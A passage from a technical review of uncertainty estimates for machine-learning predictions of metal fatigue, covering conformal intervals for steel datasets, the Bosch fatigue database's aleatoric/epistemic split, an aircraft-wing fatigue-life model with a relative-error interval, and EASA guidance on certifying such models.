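| Group-wise conformal | 12% | 14% | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| Gaussian process | 38% | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two findings of the first study still hold. Split conformal prediction fails on four of the five datasets, including the steels, and group-wise conformal prediction fails on none. The Gaussian process is harder to judge because Boruah trained it on only 2,000 cases from each of the three largest datasets to save computing time.

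Two other conclusions changed. Conformalized quantile regression counted as a failure in the first study, but by this criterion it fails only on the band gaps. More than half of those values are exactly zero, which made the correction Q zero in every split. Normalised conformal prediction was among the methods that worked in the first study, but by this criterion it fails on three datasets. For the superconductors, its coverage in the third quarter is only 83.5%.

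The percentage of splits that exceed the limit depends on the size of the dataset as well as the size of the problem. Normalised conformal prediction has an excess of 3.3 points on the house prices and exceeds the limit in every split. Conformalized quantile regression has an excess of 6.1 points on the steels, nearly twice as large, but exceeds the limit in only 24% of splits because 88 test steels are too few to reveal a problem of that size reliably. Passing this test on the steels is therefore weak evidence that a method's coverage is even.

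The correction also matters less to an engineer who already has a strong steel in mind. It accounts for picking the worst quarter after seeing the results, but this engineer knows in advance which quarter is relevant. In the strongest quarter, which contains about 109 steels, conformalized quantile regression covered 81.6% of the steels in the first study and 79.7% with the new splits. If the true coverage were 90%, chance would typically move a figure based on that many steels by about three points, so a shortfall of eight to ten points is probably real. The correction weakens Boruah's original explanation for the shortfall, but it does not make the method a good choice for strong steels.

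Normalised conformal prediction still looks good for the NIMS steels, where it has the smallest excess of the four conformal methods. Its failures elsewhere show that it depends on how well the second model predicts the size of the errors, and an engineer would have to check this on every new dataset.

### Whether group-wise intervals have to be wider

In the first study, group-wise intervals were 9% wider on average than split conformal ones. Boruah suspected that the small calibration groups were the cause. A group-wise interval uses the 21st smallest error in a group of 22, which is at the 95th percentile, while the split conformal interval uses the 80th smallest of 87, which is only at the 92nd.

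To test this, Boruah added a version that uses the 90th percentile of each group without the allowance for small numbers. At this matched level, the group-wise intervals are narrower on average than the split conformal ones, at 78.1 MPa compared with 93.9 MPa for the steels and 15.1 MPa compared with 16.4 MPa for concrete. Coverage stays almost equal across the four quarters, so the even coverage comes from the grouping, not the higher percentile.

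Boruah concludes that group-wise calibration does not in itself widen the intervals. For the steels, this comparison is not quite fair, because the narrower intervals cover only 86.5% of the test steels, compared with 91.2% for split conformal prediction. A small group needs the higher percentile to reach 90% coverage. By the counting argument, the 21st smallest of 22 errors gives an expected coverage of 21/23, or 91.3%, almost the same as the 90.9% of split conformal prediction. Part of the extra width therefore comes from calibrating with 22 steels instead of 87, and an engineer who wants 90% coverage has to accept it.

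The three larger datasets provide better evidence. On these, the ordinary group-wise intervals have almost the same coverage as the split conformal ones but are 4% narrower for house prices, 12% for superconductors and 19% for band gaps. With enough calibration data, group-wise intervals can narrow more where errors are small than they widen where errors are large.

The average width is also a poor guide to the width for any one steel. With the new splits, the ordinary group-wise intervals for the steels were 8% wider overall than the split conformal ones, but they were 18 to 30% narrower in the three lower-strength quarters and about twice as wide in the strongest quarter.

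### Groups smaller than the calibration groups

Group-wise conformal prediction guarantees average coverage only for the groups used in calibration. Within each group, it is ordinary split conformal prediction with a single width, so coverage can still be too low in part of a group. Boruah tested this by dividing each quarter in half. On the three largest datasets, coverage in the worst of the eight groups fell further below the overall coverage than chance allows in 66 to 100% of splits. For the superconductors, the share of such splits rose from 24% with four groups to 100% with eight.

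The steel dataset is too small for this test, since some of the eight groups contained only one test steel. It could still have the same problem, because the strongest quarter, about 109 steels, probably mixes carburized steels with spring steels and hard low-alloy steels, whose errors may differ.

The choice of grouping variable also matters. When Boruah sorted the steels by chromium content but still calibrated in groups based on predicted strength, the excess was 3.6 points for the group-wise method and 3.8 points for split conformal prediction, so the group-wise method lost nearly all of its advantage.

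An engineer might prefer to calibrate by type of steel, but some types are too rare. The dataset has 18 spring steels, and a random division would put three or four of them in the calibration set. With four, the formula requires the fifth smallest of four errors, which does not exist, so the interval is infinitely wide. A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration steels, and with nine to 18 it uses the largest error among them. Even with four groups of similar size, the interval used the largest error in 26% of the group calibrations in Boruah's study.

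Measuring a group's coverage takes more data than calibrating it. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) recommends hundreds of test cases per group to estimate coverage within about a percentage point. Braun and colleagues avoid fixed groups by training a classifier to predict, from the inputs, whether an interval will contain the measured value. If every case had a 90% chance of being covered, no classifier could do better than always forecasting 90%, so a classifier that does better on new data shows that coverage is uneven. Coverage may still be uneven if the classifier does no better, because a stronger classifier or more data might reveal a pattern.

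### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every steel

Ideally, an interval would have a 90% chance of containing the true strength for each recipe. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions, a result they credit to work from 2012 and 2014. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same result differently.

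Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give a short proof. Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage for every recipe, whatever the relation between recipe and strength. Choose any recipe and any absurd strength, say 5,000 MPa, and imagine a world identical to ours except that a tiny share ε of all steels have exactly this recipe and strength. Because inputs such as carbon content vary continuously, practically no other steel has exactly the same recipe. In the imagined world, the interval for this recipe must therefore include 5,000 MPa at least 90% of the time.

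The probability that a dataset of n steels from that world contains any of the odd steels is at most nε. If ε is small enough, the method almost always gets the same data as in our world and must produce the same interval. So in our world, too, the interval includes 5,000 MPa at least 90% of the time. The same argument works for any other strength and any other recipe, so the intervals must be infinitely wide at least 90% of the time. The proof depends on continuous inputs, although Boruah describes the result as being about continuous targets.

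Real fatigue strength does not jump to 5,000 MPa at one exact carbon content. Barber and colleagues note that if strength varies smoothly with the inputs, methods can approach the ideal as data grows. The theorem rules out a guarantee without such assumptions, but a method can still have good coverage for most steels in practice.

A weaker guarantee would be 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a quarter of all steels, without anyone having to name the groups in advance. Intervals with 97.5% overall coverage achieve this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 10% of it. With 87 calibration steels, the half-width would be the second-largest error. Extending the guarantee to groups as small as a tenth of all steels would require 99% overall coverage, and 87 steels are too few to give a finite interval at that level. Barber and colleagues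 prove that no method with this kind of guarantee can produce much narrower intervals. Group-wise calibration is much easier because it names a few groups in advance.

### Steels unlike the calibration steels

All the conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability, which extrapolation breaks. If an engineer calibrates on low-alloy steels and then predicts the strength of a stainless steel, the error of that prediction is no longer equally likely to take any of the 88 places in the ranking and will probably be among the largest. The interval still has its usual width, so the engineer can't tell from it that the guarantee no longer holds.

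Coverage can fall far below its target when a model is used on data from a different source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that diagnose kidney disease, with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage was between 80 and 98% on patients from the same dataset, but between 21 and 25% on patients from a different database.

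Weighting can sometimes correct for a moderate shift in the inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues used 1,503 noise measurements on aircraft wing sections and drew test cases so that certain inputs were more common than in the calibration data. Coverage fell from 90.2% to 82.2%. They then weighted each calibration error by how much more common its inputs were among the test cases, and coverage rose to 90.8%. With weighting, coverage varied more from trial to trial because a few heavily weighted errors largely determined the interval width.

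The weights have to be known or estimated from many new cases. The researchers knew them in this experiment because they had created the shift themselves, but an engineer with one new steel has no such information. The new case also has its own weight, which the method assigns to an infinitely large error as a precaution. If 87 calibration steels each have a weight of 1 and the new steel has a weight of 10, its share is 10/97. This is just over the 10% that a 90% interval can leave out, so the interval becomes infinitely wide. That width at least reflects how few similar steels are in the data. For a steel family with no similar steels in the data, the weights are undefined.

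Weighting also assumes that the same inputs still lead to the same strengths. A change from rotating bending to push-pull loading breaks this assumption.

Another option is to calibrate on whole groups. *Prediction of lattice thermal conductivity of half-Heusler compounds by machine learning* (2026) predicts how well a family of crystals conducts heat, and tests each compound against an interval built only from errors in other chemical clusters. The 90% intervals contained 36 of 39 measured values. The paper calls this a weak test because it would detect only a cluster whose errors were very different from those in the others. For steels, the equivalent would be to hold out one family at a time and calibrate on the errors for the held-out families. This would probably give wider intervals than dividing the data at random.

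Boruah did not try this, and the later study also divides the steels at random. The two studies' evidence on conformal intervals for fatigue strength comes from one author, one type of point model and 437 steels tested by one institute. It favours group-wise or normalised intervals over intervals of a single width for steels like those in the dataset. For a steel from another source, the closest evidence is the very low coverage that Volkov and colleagues found when they predicted tensile strength for unseen sources.

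## The Bosch fatigue database: more data or better measurements

Boruah's data all come from one institute, which tested smooth steel bars in rotating bending. The engineering company Bosch has a database that combines data from that institute with tests on notched specimens, stainless steels and other types of loading. *Analysis of data-driven models for predicting fatigue strength of steel components* (Frie, Kolyshkin and Eberl, 2024) uses this database to compare six models that report uncertainty. It also splits the uncertainty into an aleatoric part, the spread that remains for the same recorded inputs, and an epistemic part, which comes from too little data or the wrong model. If the split is right, it can help engineers decide whether to spend money on testing more steels, when the epistemic part is large, or on measuring more about each steel, when the aleatoric part is large.

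### From 1,250 S-N curves to 853 entries

The database combines NIMS data, the German DaBef collection and Bosch's own tests. It holds about 1,250 S-N experiments on roughly 30,000 specimens of 58 steels, or about 24 specimens per experiment. Frie and colleagues fitted a curve to each experiment and read off the stress at which half the specimens fail within 20 million cycles. The models predict this median strength, in which much of the scatter between specimens averages out. The error bars therefore show how well the models predict the median of a batch, and a designer has to allow separately for the scatter between individual parts.

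The shorter of two input lists has 21 entries, covering composition, tensile properties, surface hardness, the size and notch shape of the specimen, and the type of loading. The longer list adds ten details of the heat treatment. Frie and colleagues removed every curve with a missing value, almost a third of the data. Of the 853 remaining curves, 82 are for stainless steels, 64 for case-hardened steels (which have a hard surface over a softer core) and 707 for all other steels.

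One input is the fatigue strength predicted by the FKM guideline, a German design method for machine parts. The guideline estimates fatigue strength from tensile strength, then adjusts it for loading, size, notches and surface roughness. Its root-mean-square error on this database is 90 MPa. Part of that error is deliberate, because the guideline is meant to underestimate strength for safety. For example, if its predictions were 60 MPa too low on average, the remaining spread would be √(90² − 60²), or 67 MPa.

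### Splitting an ensemble's variance

A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. For each steel, network j predicts a mean strength μⱼ and a variance σⱼ². With M networks and an average prediction of μ*, the total variance is

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σⱼ² + (1/M) Σ (μⱼ − μ*)²

The first term, the average of the networks' own variances, is the aleatoric estimate. The second, the spread of their means, is the epistemic estimate. Three hypothetical networks illustrate the calculation.

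| Network | Predicted strength (MPa) | Its own standard deviation (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 30 |
| B | 520 | 40 |
| C | 540 | 50 |

The average prediction is 520 MPa. The aleatoric variance is (900 + 1,600 + 2,500)/3, or 1,667, and the epistemic variance is (400 + 0 + 400)/3, or 267. They add up to 1,933, which gives a standard deviation of 44 MPa. If more data made the three networks agree completely without changing their own variances, the standard deviation would fall only to 41 MPa.

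For an unfamiliar steel, the same networks might predict 420, 520 and 620 MPa. The epistemic variance would then be 6,667 MPa² and the total standard deviation 91 MPa, so more data could greatly reduce the uncertainty.

### Six models and two scores

Four of the other models are also neural networks. A Bayesian network uses probability distributions as weights, and Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons each time it makes a prediction. A third method saves several versions of one network during training, and an evidential network outputs both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. The sixth model is a random forest with jackknife error bars similar to those in FUELS. These error bars cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

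Frie and colleagues scored the models by root-mean-square error and by negative log-likelihood (NLL), which also takes the error bar into account. For one steel with measured strength y,

NLL = ln σ + (y − μ)² / 2σ² + constant

and lower is better. Suppose a prediction is off by 30 MPa. Without the constant, the score is 6.8 for an error bar of 10 MPa, 3.9 for 30 MPa and 4.6 for 90 MPa. The NLL therefore penalizes error bars that are too wide as well as those that are too narrow, but the penalty for overconfidence is much harsher.

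The deep ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood and the random forest had the lowest root-mean-square error, so each did best on the score it was trained to minimize. When Frie and colleagues trained the ensemble on squared error instead, its predictions became more accurate, but still less accurate than the forest's. They tuned each model's settings on test data, so all the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

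### Why another study prefers different models

Chang, Basvoju and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling and Uncertainty Quantification of Fatigue Life in Metal Alloys*, rank the methods differently. They predicted the logarithm of fatigue life for one titanium dataset and three NIMS datasets on carbon steel, and rated Gaussian processes and one type of Bayesian network as the most reliable. The table shows most of their results for 378 push-pull tests on steel.

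| Model | R² | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean width (log life) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, sampled weights | 0.45 | 93.7% | 1.85 |
| Gaussian process | 0.55 | 91.8% | 1.54 |
| Natural gradient boosting | 0.51 | 94.2% | 1.60 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.61 | 60.7% | 0.52 |
| Bayesian network, variational | 0.52 | 49.0% | 0.53 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.54 | 30.6% | 0.29 |

The deep ensemble predicts best, but almost four lives in ten fall outside its intervals, probably mainly because of how Chang and colleagues built it. Their ensemble has five small networks that predict only a mean, and its interval extends three standard deviations of the networks' predictions to each side. The interval therefore includes the second term of the variance formula but omits the first, the scatter. In the invented example, such an interval would be ±49 MPa. It would cover 73% of cases if the errors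 follow a bell curve with the full standard deviation of 44 MPa. Frie and colleagues' networks each predict a variance as well, so their intervals include the scatter.

The two studies also predict different quantities. The life of a single specimen varies much more than a median strength fitted to two dozen specimens, so leaving out the scatter does more harm when predicting lives.

The studies' findings on Bayesian networks conflict less than their rankings suggest. Frie and colleagues used a variational network, which approximates the distribution of the weights with a simpler one, and it did worse than their ensemble. The variational network also had poor coverage in Chang and colleagues' tests. Chang and colleagues recommend a network whose weights they sampled by a slower method. Frie and colleagues tested neither that kind of network nor a Gaussian process, so neither study compares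 the recommended models with an ensemble that includes scatter.

Chang and colleagues also calculate a combined score, 0.75 × coverage + 0.25/width, which gives too much weight to narrow intervals. It ranks Monte Carlo dropout first on the push-pull tests, although 69% of the fatigue lives fall outside that model's intervals.

Chang and colleagues repeated the tests with an extra input, the life predicted by a standard S-N equation, and reported better results. But the published figures for push-pull and torsion tests with this input are identical to the last digit, so at least one set must have been copied by mistake.

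### Recalibration by one factor

Frie and colleagues tried to improve their two best models' error bars by multiplying them all by one factor, which they chose using held-out steels to minimize the miscalibration area. This greatly improved the forest's NLL but worsened the ensemble's, and they could not explain why.

One possible explanation is that the miscalibration area and the NLL can be lowest at different recalibration factors. Suppose ten steels all have error bars of 30 MPa, and nine of the predictions are off by 10 MPa and one by 90 MPa. The root-mean-square error is 30 MPa, so a shared width of 30 MPa gives the lowest possible NLL, 3.9 without the constant. But nine of the ten errors are much smaller than expected from a bell curve of that width. The miscalibration area is smallest when the error bars shrink to about 17 MPa, which raises the NLL to 4.4 because the one large error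 counts far more heavily. A few such errors could have made recalibration harmful for the ensemble.

The choice of held-out steels may also have contributed. Frie and colleagues used the same steels to decide when to stop training the networks, so the ensemble's errors on them were probably slightly smaller than on new steels. A factor based on these smaller errors would make the ensemble's error bars too narrow. The forest's training did not use the held-out steels in this way.

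Frie and colleagues calculated the factor only for the large group of general steels. A single factor for all three groups made the NLL worse for stainless and case-hardened steels. The researchers argue that these groups fail in different ways, so their error bars may not be wrong by the same proportion. Calculating a factor for each group would need more data than the researchers had, since a random 15% of the case-hardened steels is only about ten entries.

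### Stainless steels are easiest and case-hardened steels hardest

Both models predicted stainless steels best, general steels slightly less well and case-hardened steels much worse. The amount of data cannot explain this order, because the general group has more than eight times as many entries as the stainless group.

According to Frie and colleagues, the fatigue strength of stainless steels is easy to predict because they usually fail in the same way, with cracks starting at the surface where the metal slips, and because it rises almost in proportion to tensile strength, which is one of the inputs. In case-hardened and other very strong steels, cracks often start at inclusions, and the database does not record their size, shape or distribution.

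The ensemble's split of the variance into epistemic and aleatoric parts fits this account. As expected, the epistemic part was larger for the two small groups than for the general steels, but it was only a small fraction of the total in every group. The aleatoric part was largest for the case-hardened steels. Frie and colleagues conclude that more data on high-strength steels would reduce the epistemic part, but that large errors would remain without better inputs.

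They propose recording inclusions, surface roughness and residual stresses (those locked into the metal by hardening or machining). Compression at the surface, for example, helps keep cracks closed. The existing inputs contain some indirect information about residual stress, through surface hardness and carburizing conditions, but none about roughness.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Frie and colleagues did not add any of these measurements and check whether the errors shrank. Their closest test was adding the ten heat-treatment inputs, which improved the NLL of every model except the Bayesian network. The added inputs helped the forest in all three groups but made the ensemble worse on case-hardened steels. That group has only 64 entries, which may have been too few for the networks to learn how the extra inputs relate to fatigue strength.

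The FKM prediction, used as an input, may also introduce errors into the models' predictions. The guideline is valid only up to a tensile strength of 1,400 MPa, and about half of the case-hardened steels exceed that limit. Leaving this input out for those steels would be a simple test that requires no new measurements.

Some of the missing measurements are also easier to use than others. A laboratory can measure roughness and residual stress before a part goes into service, but it can identify the inclusion that started a crack only after the part has broken. For a new part, the model would need an estimate of the largest inclusion, based on polished samples from the same heat.

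Better inputs are hard to get from existing tests. Centola, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for preventing fatigue failures in Additively Manufactured SS316L*, collected 518 fatigue results on 3D-printed stainless steel from 17 articles. Their inputs include heat treatments and surface treatments such as polishing. They also wanted to record the printer and the powder, which affect the metal's properties, but few articles named them, so the team left both out to keep as many results as possible.

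### What the learning curves measure

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes as its training data grow. Frie and colleagues drew one for the general steels by training on random subsets of the data. The forest's error fell as data were added, but the curve was nearly flat by the full dataset. They expect more data to help only marginally.

This probably holds for more data of the same kind. But the 853 entries come from at most 58 steels, or about 15 curves per steel. If a random subset keeps a quarter of all curves, the chance that it contains none of a steel's 15 curves is 0.75¹⁵, or 1.3%, so even the small subsets contain nearly all the steels. The learning curve therefore mostly measures the value of testing the same steels again with other notches, sizes or loads, and is weak evidence about the value of adding new steels.

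The random test sets also contain mostly familiar steels, so the networks' predictions tend to agree and the epistemic part of the uncertainty is small. A better test for a company planning to use new steels would exclude all data on some steels from training and plot the learning curve against the number of steels.

The ensemble's learning curve is harder to interpret. Its root-mean-square error stayed about the same as data were removed, and Frie and colleagues cannot explain why. They also contradict themselves on its negative log-likelihood (NLL), saying first that it improved with more data and later that it improved with less.

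### Aleatoric uncertainty that depends on the amount of data

The ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty rose slightly as the researchers removed data, although their definition of aleatoric uncertainty rules this out. They suggest that with too little data, the networks fail to learn the underlying relationship and include part of their own error in their estimates of scatter.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, describe how this happens. On average over many possible training sets and random starts, the squared error of a prediction has three parts:

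expected squared error = scatter + variance of the predictions + bias²

Bias is the error that remains in the average prediction. The ensemble formula has no term for it, so it is usually included in the aleatoric estimate. Suppose two types of steel have average strengths of 490 and 550 MPa, each with a standard deviation of 20 MPa, and every network predicts 520 MPa for both. Each network then fits a variance of 20² + 30², or 1,300 MPa², which is a standard deviation of 36 MPa. The epistemic estimate is zero because the networks' predictions are identical, but 69% of the variance in the aleatoric estimate comes from bias, which a better model could remove.

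Jiménez and colleagues tested eight methods on simulated data for which they knew the true curve and scatter. On one side of the input range, where the curve oscillated rapidly and data were scarce, the deep ensemble's aleatoric estimate included its own errors as well as the scatter. As the training set grew from 50 to 500 examples, the epistemic estimate shrank, but the aleatoric estimate stayed too high. A low epistemic estimate therefore does not mean that the aleatoric estimate can be trusted.

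This weakens the case for better measurements, because the large aleatoric estimate for case-hardened steels could partly be bias. The random forest, which works quite differently from a neural network, also predicted these steels much worse than the others, which is some evidence that bias is not the whole explanation. But both models had the same 64 entries and the same doubtful FKM input, so their poor predictions do not identify which measurement is missing.

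### Whether the two kinds can be separated at all

The epistemic estimate is the disagreement among the networks in a deep ensemble. These networks all have the same training data, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness of training, as Jiménez and colleagues point out. It does not measure how much the predictions would change with a different sample of steels. Young proves that under some training conditions the disagreement shrinks to zero while real uncertainty remains. Under others, the disagreement depends on how large the programmer makes the random starting weights.

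In practice, the two estimates often rise and fall together. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* cites a comparison of twelve methods in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999. If the correlation were that high for steels, both estimates would be highest for nearly the same steels, and an engineer could not use them to decide which steels need more data and which need better measurements.

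Part of this correlation is mathematical, at least for classifiers, which predict categories. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a small ensemble is very confident, the aleatoric estimate must be larger than the epistemic one. Adding networks to the ensemble reduces this problem. The variance formula for fatigue strength has no such restriction, because a network can predict any mean with any variance. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers, however, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks, so a small epistemic share can result from the choice of network as well as from plentiful data.

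Researchers disagree about what this means for the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two categories are too few for all the quantities people want to distinguish. They find that popular measures can be poor estimates of what they are meant to measure but can still help in choosing new data. Others defend the distinction. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, quote Sale and colleagues (2026), who blame the failures on particular mathematical frameworks. Alamri and colleagues' own framework adds a third term for the gap between the model and reality. Calculating that term generally requires knowing the truth, so an ensemble cannot supply it.

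A more practical response is to train the two estimates separately, as *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) does for classification. One part of the network learns to predict the model's errors and another learns how much human annotators disagree, which greatly reduces the correlation between the two estimates. In fatigue data, the differences between heats of the same grade with the same treatment are a counterpart to annotator disagreement, but nobody in these studies has tried training on them.

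Even a perfect method would depend on its inputs. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of two groups of data points that overlap when plotted by one feature but separate when plotted by two. Adding the second feature reduces the aleatoric uncertainty but increases the epistemic uncertainty, because it leaves more empty space between the points. Better measurements can therefore create a need for more data. If Bosch began to record inclusion sizes, it would need enough steels with different inclusion sizes for a model to learn their effect.

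Some engineers therefore treat the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as a choice. According to the ICLR Blogposts article, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen hold that the labels only communicate which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce. The effect of inclusions is then aleatoric (scatter) for a company that will never examine them, and epistemic (missing knowledge) for one that owns a suitable microscope.

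### Estimating the scatter from repeated heats

A company can estimate the unavoidable error directly if its database contains pairs of heats with nearly identical recorded inputs and test conditions. No model that uses only those inputs can predict the difference in measured strength within a pair. If the root-mean-square difference is 40 MPa, the standard deviation of the scatter is 40/√2, or about 28 MPa.

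The company can then compare this figure with the model's error on similar steels that it was not trained on. If the root-mean-square error is 30 MPa, it is already close to the limit, and only new inputs can reduce it much. If the error is 60 MPa, more data or a better model could remove much of it. The company should make this comparison separately for case-hardened steels, whose scatter may be much larger, and it needs enough pairs for a stable estimate. With only 64 case-hardened entries, Bosch might have to test a few more heats of the same grades first.

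## Aircraft structures: from a prediction interval to a design value

Frie and colleagues predicted the stress at which half the specimens of a steel fail. No designer would let a part run at that stress, so designers use a design value, which is a strength or life set low enough to make failure very unlikely. Aircraft makers derive such values from tests and long chains of calculation. In *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures*, Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues (2025) trained a model to replace part of that calculation for a wing, and attached an interval to each predicted life.

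### A model that imitates a calculation

The conventional calculation divides a flight into segments such as taxi, climb and cruise. Airflow simulations give the loads on the wing in each segment, and structural simulations turn these loads into stresses at particular points. Engineers then count the stress cycles. The largest occurs once per flight, as the aircraft takes off and lands, while gusts and manoeuvres add many smaller ones. An S-N curve gives the damage from each cycle, and Miner's rule adds it up.

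Suppose the ground-air-ground cycle alone would use up a part's life in 50,000 flights, and gusts and manoeuvres alone in 200,000. By Miner's rule, one flight uses up 1/50,000 + 1/200,000 = 1/40,000 of the part's life, so the part lasts 40,000 flights. Ladrón and colleagues count a part as failed once it has a detectable crack.

Engineers have to repeat the simulations for every new type of mission, so planning maintenance for a new operator is slow and expensive. The model is meant to give quick estimates alongside the conventional method. Its data cover 38 locations on the wing of a tactical aircraft, seven missions, and four values of the stress concentration factor, which is the highest local stress at a hole or notch divided by the nominal stress. The team removed extreme and unrealistic cases from the resulting 1,064 combinations.

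A single neural network learned the task poorly, so the team split it into three steps:

1. Predict the stresses at each location from flight parameters such as speed, altitude and fuel weight.
2. Predict the damage per flight from the average stresses, with one network for the ground-air-ground cycle and another for gusts and manoeuvres.
3. Add the two kinds of damage and calculate the life with Miner's rule.

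The "true" lives in the data come from the conventional calculation, not from observed cracking in wings, so the model's error is only its difference from that calculation. Miner's rule ignores how one load changes the damage done by the next. If this made the calculated life twice the real one, a model that reproduced the calculation exactly would also predict twice the real life.

### An interval built from relative errors

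| Error in predicted life | All test cases | Lives of 1,000 to 1,000,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.37% | 3.99% |
| Median | 3.60% | 2.88% |
| Largest | 424.89% | 17.65% |

A few extreme cases account for most of the difference between the columns. An error above 100% can only be an overestimate, so the worst prediction was more than five times the calculated life. Ladrón and colleagues argue that poor predictions above a million flights pose no safety hazard, which is reasonable because an aircraft flying twice a day would need almost 1,400 years to make that many flights. But the argument also requires that the model never predict a very long life for a weak location, because an engineer sees only the predicted life. The model met this requirement in the test, where no life within the range was off by more than 17.65%.

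To build the interval, the team took the relative errors of the calibration cases within this range,

relative error = |predicted life − calculated life| / calculated life

and found the value that 95% of them stay below, averaged over many random resamples. The result was 13.5%. The method closely resembles split conformal prediction, with errors in per cent instead of megapascals. A predicted life of 60,000 flights gets an interval from 51,900 to 68,100.

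The formula divides by the calculated life, but the published interval is a percentage of the predicted life. Solving the formula for the calculated life gives a range from 60,000/1.135 to 60,000/0.865, or 52,900 to 69,400 flights. The published lower end is slightly lower than necessary, which is conservative.

Coverage on the test cases was 95.24%, with a confidence interval from 88.25 to 98.69%. These figures match 80 of 84 cases falling inside the prediction interval. The confidence interval treats the cases as independent, but they come from at most 38 location-mission pairs, each with up to four stress concentration factors. If the model gets the stress wrong for a pair, the error affects all its cases, so the true coverage is less certain than the published range implies. The team had also used the calibration cases to tune the networks, which probably makes the errors on those cases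 a little too small.

For each wing location, the team trained on five missions and tested on another. This is harder than a random split, which would have put the same location and mission in both sets with different stress concentration factors. But every location appears in the training data, and almost certainly every mission does too, at other locations, so the test covers only new combinations of known locations and missions on one type of aircraft.

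Errors may be larger for less typical missions. Mission A has unusual altitudes and masses, and the average error in its steady-flight stress was 1.12%, compared with 0.60 to 0.79% for the others. This is still small, but the interval is the same ±13.5% for an unusual mission as for a typical one. Ladrón and colleagues list intervals that depend on the inputs as future work.

### Scatter factors

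Engineers divide a calculated fatigue life by a scatter factor to get a life they are willing to allow. According to Ladrón and colleagues, the factor accounts for variability in the material and for the uncertainty of life prediction in general. If the logarithms of the lives follow a bell curve, it can be calculated as

scatter factor = 10^(z × s)

where s is the standard deviation in decades and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the permitted failure probability. For an invented scatter of 0.2 decades and a probability of 1 in 1,000, z is 3.09 and the factor is 4.15. A calculated life of 60,000 flights then becomes an allowed life of about 14,500.

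The lower end of the model's interval, 51,900 flights, is more than three times as long. Using it as an allowed life would be a serious mistake, because the interval covers only how far the model may be from the conventional calculation. It does not cover the difference between that calculation and real wings, which the scatter factor allows for.

An engineer can combine the two by adding their variances. If the model's errors also follow a bell curve, an interval of ±13.5% with 95% coverage corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.028 decades. The combined standard deviation is √(0.2² + 0.028²), or 0.202 decades, which raises the factor from 4.15 to 4.21 and lowers the allowed life by about 200 flights. So for familiar missions, replacing the simulations with the model reduces the allowed life very little. The engineer also has to know whether the S-N curve behind the training data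 describes the median specimen or already includes a safety margin, because otherwise the allowed life may include that margin twice or not at all.

### EASA's guidance on machine learning

The word "certifiable" in the paper's title refers to its statistical checks. They follow *Towards certification* (2024), which sets out ten validation steps and applies them to predicting stress-related failures in aircraft structures. Approval is up to the authorities. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described its expectations in the second issue of a concept paper in March 2024, as guidelines to prepare for later rules. A proposed third issue, released for comment in June 2026 (EASA, 2026), would extend the guidelines to further techniques and more autonomous systems. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act.

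The second issue asks an applicant to define the model's operational design domain, the range of conditions it is designed for. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on another. For a steel model, the domain could allow 2% silicon only in steels with little nickel, which would exclude the untested recipe that is high in both. Experts should check that the parameters are complete and correct. In operation, the system should detect inputs outside the domain and handle them safely.

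EASA expects this monitoring to be relatively simple for tabular data. That seems optimistic for steel recipes, because 437 steels don't cover most combinations of 25 inputs. Defining the domain is also hard. According to Stefani (2026), applicants must demonstrate that it is complete. A domain that omits inclusion size, for example, would be incomplete for very strong steels. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that developers get only limited guidance on how to define the domain.

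EASA asks applicants to list every source of uncertainty and classify it as aleatory (EASA's word for aleatoric) or epistemic. Applicants should reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as practical and allow for the rest without compromising safety. Requirements on the data and the training address epistemic uncertainty. The Bosch study showed that it is difficult for a model to split its own variance into these two parts, but an applicant can draw up the list without such a split. For the wing, random gusts are a source of aleatory uncertainty, and a type of mission missing from the data is a source of epistemic uncertainty.

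The guidance also warns that estimates of a model's error on new data are averages, and suggests looking for regions of the domain where large errors are concentrated. With the NIMS steels, an applicant would find them in the strongest quarter. When a safety assessment needs a failure probability, EASA wants a conservative estimate, but acknowledges that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

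Because a design tool is not installed on the aircraft, how closely an authority examines it depends on how engineers use it. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on the outputs without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. An airline that repeated the conventional calculation for every predicted life might not need to qualify the tool, but it would save little work.

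### Low values from test data

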